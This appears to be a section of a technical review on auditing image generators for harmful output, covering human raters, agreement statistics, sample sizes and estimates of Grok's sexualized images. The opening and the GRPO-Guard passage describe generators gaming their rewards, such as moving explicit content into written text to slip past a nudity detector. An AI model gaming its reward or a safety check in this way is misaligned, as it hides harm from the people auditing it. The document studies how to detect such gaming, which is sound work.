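Harmful content could still move into written text, as Black and colleagues' generator suggests by writing a number above its turtles. A reward that combines a CLIP score with a nudity penalty might similarly favour pictures with the prompt's explicit words written on them, because CLIP can partly recognise written words and the nudity detector would not flag them. No experiment here tested this. Researchers could test it by running text recognition on images generated from the same explicit prompts before and after training.

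*Safety Alignment Backfires* doesn't show gaming either. ESD and SDD don't train against a detector's score, and neither does the later fine-tuning on anime. When the nudity returns, NudeNet flags it, so the measured rate rises along with the harm. The experiments didn't include a generator trained on a safety reward, so they don't show whether that kind of training would hold up better or worse after fine-tuning.

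## Human audits: what raters catch, where they disagree and how many images they must see

People can notice harm that no detector looks for, such as a slur on a panda's sign, but they also miss some harm and disagree about what counts as harmful. The result of a human audit therefore depends on who the raters are, how the auditor combines their votes and how many images they see.

### Harmful images that classifiers passed

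*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest to find harmless-sounding prompts that produce harmful images. One such prompt, "a slightly stubbed toe, nothing gory", produced a bloody image. Participants submitted 1,518 prompt-image pairs, with images from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. Five professional raters with safety training then judged each pair. Seven image classifiers also scored each image, and an image counted as flagged if any classifier gave a probability of harm above 50%.

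| | Classifiers flagged the image | Classifiers passed the image |
|---|---|---|
| People called it harmful | 60.6% | 9.9% |
| People called it safe | 3.7% | 25.7% |

Human raters found harm in about 150 images that all seven classifiers had passed. Although the classifiers had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 87% against the human labels, more than a quarter of the images they passed were harmful.

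That share is so high because participants submitted only images they considered harmful. If 5% of a generator's images were harmful and the classifiers kept the same error rates, only about 0.8% of the images they passed would be harmful. The human labels also lean towards "harmful", because an image counted as safe only if at least three of the five raters called it safe. The raters may therefore have been split or unsure about some of the 150.

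### What agreement statistics measure

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of images to which two raters give the same label. It can greatly overstate agreement when harm is rare. Suppose two raters each call 50 of 1,000 images harmful, but only 20 images are flagged by both. They agree on 94% of all the images, but on only 20 of the 80 that at least one of them called harmful.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

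κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each call 5% of the images harmful and agree on 94% of all images, their chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.37. If both had called half the images harmful, the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88. An audit of a safety-tuned generator, where harm should be rare, can therefore have a low kappa even when the raters seldom disagree.

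Fleiss' kappa, which Qu and colleagues used for UnsafeBench, extends the idea to larger groups of raters. Krippendorff's alpha also works when different people rate different images, and on a graded scale it can weight large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

Some papers instead measure how reliable the raters' average score is. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) had three adults rate each image's sexual explicitness from 1 to 5 and used an intraclass correlation to measure the reliability of their average. An average is more reliable than one person's rating, so this figure isn't comparable with a kappa for individual raters.

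### A more varied group of raters

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, had a much more varied group rate 1,000 pairs from a later, larger version of the Nibbler collection. Their dataset is called DIVE. They recruited 637 people in roughly equal numbers from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 pairs, and each pair received ratings from 20 to 30 of the groups. (The paper gives totals of both 31,980 and 35,164 ratings. The larger one probably includes attention checks.)

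The raters scored how harmful they found each image, and how harmful other people would find it, on a five-point scale with an "unsure" option. Overall agreement was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This is partly because Rastogi and colleagues favoured pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed. Agreement can be much higher on randomly chosen images. Two people who labelled 400 of these as safe or unsafe for *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.786.

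The table shows how likely a rater from one group was to give a higher harm score than a rater from another. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gen Z (18–27) higher than Gen X (44 and over) | 0.503 | 0.502 |

These differences are small, and a rater's group does little to predict how they will rate one image. The gap is clearer in the average personal harm scores, which were 1.2 for Black raters and 0.77 for White raters on a scale from 0 to 4. Some groups defined by both age and ethnicity also agreed among themselves more than broader groups did. Black Gen Z raters agreed with each other about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else, compared with 1.04 times for Gen Z as a whole.

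Small average differences can still change the verdict on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary audits by drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then comparing each average with a threshold for "unsafe". They repeated this 100 times and kept the pairs that only one side flagged in at least half the runs. Of the 450 pairs about bias, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that the remaining raters passed. For each kind of harm, women flagged 9 to 14 pairs that men passed.

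Training in safety rules doesn't remove these blind spots. Trained raters called 24% of the DIVE pairs unsafe, while LlavaGuard flagged 34% and ShieldGemma 25%. All three passed 307 of the 450 bias pairs and missed a large share of the bias that the varied group saw. An earlier study, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), found that a varied group called 25% of images unsafe that most expert raters had called safe. For some violent images, the experts saw harm that the varied group didn't, so an audit could benefit from having both.

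We can't tell whether the trained raters differed because of their training or their backgrounds, since Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic data on them. The varied group was also limited, since all its members lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and spoke fluent English.

Small language models don't yet seem able to stand in for these groups. Rastogi and colleagues told a four-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open model, to rate images as a person of a given age, gender and ethnicity would. This raised the correlation between its ratings and the group's real ratings from 0.02 to 0.23, which is still low.

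### How a majority vote can hide a harm

The Nibbler results show how many reported harms can drop out of the count when an auditor combines votes. The table gives the number of images in which participants saw each kind of harm, and the number in which at least one, two or three of the five trained raters saw it.

| Kind of harm | Participants | At least 1 rater | At least 2 | At least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
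| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 792 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 267 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 22 | 3 |
| Hate symbols and harassment | 36 | 119 | 14 | 4 |
| Other | 94 | 278 | 98 | 38 |

A majority vote keeps nearly all the sexual images but only three images with stereotypes. Participants may have applied the stereotype label too freely, and one participant supplied more than a third of all submissions. But Quaye and colleagues suggest that people recognise stereotypes partly through their own background and experience, and the DIVE results support that.

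Some arithmetic shows why a majority vote does this. Suppose one person in five recognises a certain harm, perhaps because the image mocks their religion. Suppose also that each rater flags 5% of harmless images, independently of the others.

| An image counts as harmful if | Chance of catching this harm | Chance of flagging a harmless image |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 raters flags it | 67% | 23% |
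| At least 2 of 5 | 26% | 2.3% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 6% | 0.1% |

If only one in five people would flag an image as harmful, adding raters makes a majority vote less likely to catch it. With 25 raters, the chance that at least 13 flag it is about 0.04%, because the share who flag it tends to get closer to one in five as the group grows. Counting an image as harmful if even one rater flags it catches most of this harm but also produces many false alarms.

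I think an auditor should report results at several thresholds, as Quaye and colleagues did, and break them down by group when there are enough raters. Someone should also read the explanations for images with one or two flags. If fine-tuning replaced nudity with demeaning stereotypes, a majority vote could show a large fall in harm while the number of images with at least one flag stayed about the same.

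### Comparing people with an automatic judge after safety training

*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) adapts a generator to what each user wants to allow or ban. Its evaluation used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that can read images, as a judge. To check the judge, three human experts did the same task on 120 test cases, and their majority vote was treated as the correct answer.

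| Task | GPT-4.1-mini agreed with the experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two images, one from the new method and one from a baseline | 88.3% | 0.76 |
| Decide whether an image respects the user's list | 84.2% | 0.72 |

(If the task for the second row had only two possible answers, 84.2% agreement can't give a kappa above about 0.69, so that kappa may contain an error.)

When the judge and the experts disagreed, the judge tended to be slightly stricter and flag ambiguous images. People would therefore probably have found a little less harm than the judge did, whereas if the generator were gaming the judge, they would have found more. This is reassuring, but with 120 cases, the true agreement in the second row could be from about 77% to 90%. An overall agreement rate also doesn't show whether the judge makes more mistakes on the tuned generator's images than on the original's,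 so an auditor should calculate the rate separately for each generator.

Human labels can help a researcher choose a judge. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Stable Diffusion's safety filter agreed with the human labels on 59.0% of the 400 images, the Unsafe Diffusion classifier on 73.5%, and OpenAI's moderation model on 89.2%, so the researchers used the moderation model for the rest of the study. For *ShieldCLIP* (2026), three people labelled each of 1,000 generated images, and their majority label matched the automatic one on 81% of them.

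### Side-by-side ratings when a model games its reward

Raters can also compare two images directly, as they did in *GRPO-Guard*, which studied reward hacking of image rewards that don't measure safety. GRPO-Guard changes the GRPO training method to block overconfident updates that can push a generator too far towards its reward. For each of two rewards, raters compared 100 pairs of images, with one image in each pair from GRPO-Guard and the other from an ordinary training method. One reward checked objects, counts and positions, and the other checked written text. Raters judged each pair as a win, tie or loss on image quality, fit with the prompt and overall quality.

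Raters clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's images on image quality and overall quality. Under ordinary training, the generator had drifted towards very simple scenes, such as a dog and a table with little around them, and its images had leftover noise. The rewards didn't penalise these flaws, but raters noticed them when they saw the images next to better ones.

Side-by-side rating is sensitive to small differences, but 100 pairs is a fairly small sample. Without ties, a 60 to 40 result is not significant at the usual 5% level, while 61 to 39 just is. With 20 ties, one side would need to win at least 50 of the other 80 pairs to reach significance.

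For a safety audit, the raters would choose the more harmful image in each pair. These choices can't replace a harm rate, because a tuned generator could win every comparison by making slightly less graphic images that are all still harmful. Raters should also label each image on its own, preferably before they see the pair, so that the comparison doesn't influence the label.

### Setting up the audit

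The auditor starts by writing the policy, with examples of images that barely break it and images that barely pass. *FVH-Bench* (2026) had raters study the definitions and then rate ten practice images from outside the evaluation set. Practice like this reveals misunderstandings before they affect the results.

The rating form should list every kind of harm, whatever the prompt asked for. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), people found self-harm in 34.5% of the images from self-harm prompts and violence in 71.9%. A form that asked only about self-harm would have missed much of this violence, and could also miss a shift from one kind of harm to another in an audit.

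Raters shouldn't know which generator made an image. In *SHIFT*, two people judged 120 images per concept, from the original and the modified generator, without knowing which was which. They checked for objects, but the same procedure works for safety. The auditor should use the same prompts and random seeds for both generators and mix all the images in random order. If raters saw all the original generator's images first, they might be used to graphic content by the time they saw the tuned generator's. Blinding can still fail if fine-tuning gives the images a recognisable style, so it helps to ask raters afterwards to guess which generator made each image.

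Auditors must also decide whether to show raters the prompt. Raters in Nibbler and DIVE saw it, and Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the image. An explicit prompt may make an ordinary picture seem worse. But raters can recognize some stereotypes only if they see the prompt, as when "a group of typical scientists" produces only white men. One solution is to have raters label the image alone, then show them the prompt and let them add a second label.

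The auditor also needs to check that raters are paying attention. Quaye and colleagues used images with known answers for 10% of each rater's work, and raters averaged 92% accuracy on them. DIVE's five attention checks were all harmless pairs, so a rater could pass by always answering "not harmful". Rastogi and colleagues therefore also reviewed raters who gave that answer unusually often. When harm is rare, some of the known images should be harmful, because these also show how much harm the raters miss.

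### Raters' welfare and legal limits

Rating harmful images can be distressing. Rastogi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed in advance to see harmful content and hid each image until the rater chose to view it. Raters could skip any image or leave the study, and received links to mental-health resources and advice to take breaks. The professional raters in the Nibbler study had access to support designed for this kind of work.

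Letting raters skip images protects them but can bias the result. If they skip the most graphic images, the generator looks safer than it is. Auditors should report how many images raters skipped from each generator, just as they should report a vision-language judge's refusals.

Sexual images of children are the clearest case of material that is illegal to create or possess, even for research. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet, assesses every image against the threshold for criminal classification, according to its *Our Methodology and Data Standards*. An ordinary research team can't do this work itself. It should get legal advice, leave out prompts likely to produce such images and agree on a reporting procedure in case one appears anyway. The audit then provides no estimate for this harm, and its report should make that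 clear.

### How many images to rate

Suppose raters look at 300 randomly chosen images and find no harm. If the true harm rate is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of finding nothing is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

If raters find no harmful images among n, the upper bound on the harm rate is roughly 3 / n, which is 3% for 100 images, 1% for 300 and 0.3% for 1,000. A generator with a harm rate of 0.5% still has about a 22% chance of showing no harm in 300 images, even though it would produce about 5,000 harmful images per million.

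The calculation assumes that raters catch every harmful image and that the images are independent. If raters catch only 80% of harmful images, the upper bound for 300 images rises from 1% to about 1.25%. Ten images from each of 30 prompts provide less information than one image from each of 300 prompts, because images from the same prompt tend to be alike.

To detect gaming, the auditor has to compare the harm rate before and after fine-tuning, which can take many more images. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 15%, raters need to see about 120 images from each generator. A fall from 3% to 2% would take about 3,800 from each. (These figures treat the two samples as independent. Using the same prompts for both can reduce them.)

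### A two-part sample

When harmful images are rare, raters who check a simple random sample see mostly harmless ones. An auditor can use the same number of ratings more efficiently by having raters check every image that a held-out judge flags, plus a random sample of the rest.

In a hypothetical example, a tuned generator produces 10,000 images and the training classifier passes 9,900 of them. A held-out judge flags 200 of those 9,900. Human raters review all 200 and confirm that 120 are harmful. They also review 600 images drawn at random from the remaining 9,700 and find 3 harmful ones.

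| Images the training classifier passed | Number | Rated by people | Found harmful | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the held-out judge | 200 | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Passed by the held-out judge | 9,700 | 600 | 3 | 9,700 × 3 / 600 ≈ 48 |
| Total | 9,900 | 800 | 123 | about 168 |

The estimate is therefore 168 harmful images, or 1.7% of those the training classifier passed. If the auditor had checked only the flagged images, the estimate would have been 1.2%.

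Nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the 3 harmful images found among the 600 rated. That count is consistent with a true rate between about 0.1% and 1.45%, or 10 to 141 harmful images among the 9,700. The total could therefore be between 130 and 261, or 1.3% to 2.6%. Rating 1,200 of the 9,700 and finding 6 harmful images would narrow the range for the total to roughly 138 to 225. Even so, a simple random sample would need about 2,100 images to be as precise as this two-part sample of 800.

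Each of the three images stands for about 16 others, so if one is really harmless, the estimate drops from 168 to 152. If just 0.5% of harmless images are wrongly labeled harmful in the final human ratings, all three could be mistakes. One rater per image isn't enough, because even Nibbler's trained raters averaged only 92% on images with known answers. Several people should rate every image, and someone should re-examine the few that the estimate depends on.

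The audit also measures how well the held-out judge detects harm in the tuned generator's images. The judge caught 120 of an estimated 168 harmful images, a sensitivity of about 71%, with a range of 46% to 92%. The earlier corrections had to use an assumed value for this sensitivity.

To tell whether a harm rate of 1.7% reflects gaming, auditors need to compare it with the original generator's rate in a matching audit. If the original rate was 2%, most of the harm is still there, and a large fall in the training classifier's flag rate would be misleading. If it was 30%, most of the harm is gone. For a fair comparison, both audits should also include a sample of the images that the training classifier flagged.

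The audit needs 4,000 ratings, five for each of the 800 images, and the cost is manageable. DIVE's participants received $22.50 for about 55 pairs, or 41 cents per pair, and took around 40 seconds on each. At those rates, the ratings would cost about $1,640 and take about 45 hours. Nibbler's raters answered more questions and averaged just over five minutes per pair. At that pace, the ratings would take more than 330 hours.

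### Estimating millions of images from a sample

In January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate extrapolated from a sample in this way after users of X had asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to undress people in photographs. Its report, *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), used a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. An AI tool classified 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualized, which gives an estimated total of about 3 million.

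With such a large sample, chance would change the total by only about 30,000 in either direction. The tool's errors could change it by much more. The organisation reports an F1 score of 95%, which doesn't show whether the tool's mistakes were mostly misses or false alarms. If they were all false alarms, the true total would be about 2.7 million, and if they were all misses, about 3.3 million.

The definition of harm matters even more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted photorealistic images of anyone in a sexual pose or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted only images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images over nine days, or 1.8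 million, were sexualized images of women. The two estimates used different definitions, AI models and dates, and they differ by 24 percentage points, which is too much to be chance in samples this large.

Some of these studies checked only a small number of images by hand. AI Forensics' *Flash Report* states that 55% of Grok's images of people showed someone in minimal clothing, and confirms the figure with a manual check of 100 images. A sample of that size can confirm the figure only to within about 10 percentage points.

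The Center for Countering Digital Hate also identified 101 sexualized images in its sample that appeared to show children, and extrapolated to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. An AI-assisted process selected possible cases, and people then checked whether the person shown was clearly under 18, while taking steps to avoid viewing illegal material. That check removes false alarms, but it can't find images that the selection process missed. Estimating how many were missed would require a random sample of the images the process didn't flag, like the 600 in the invented audit.
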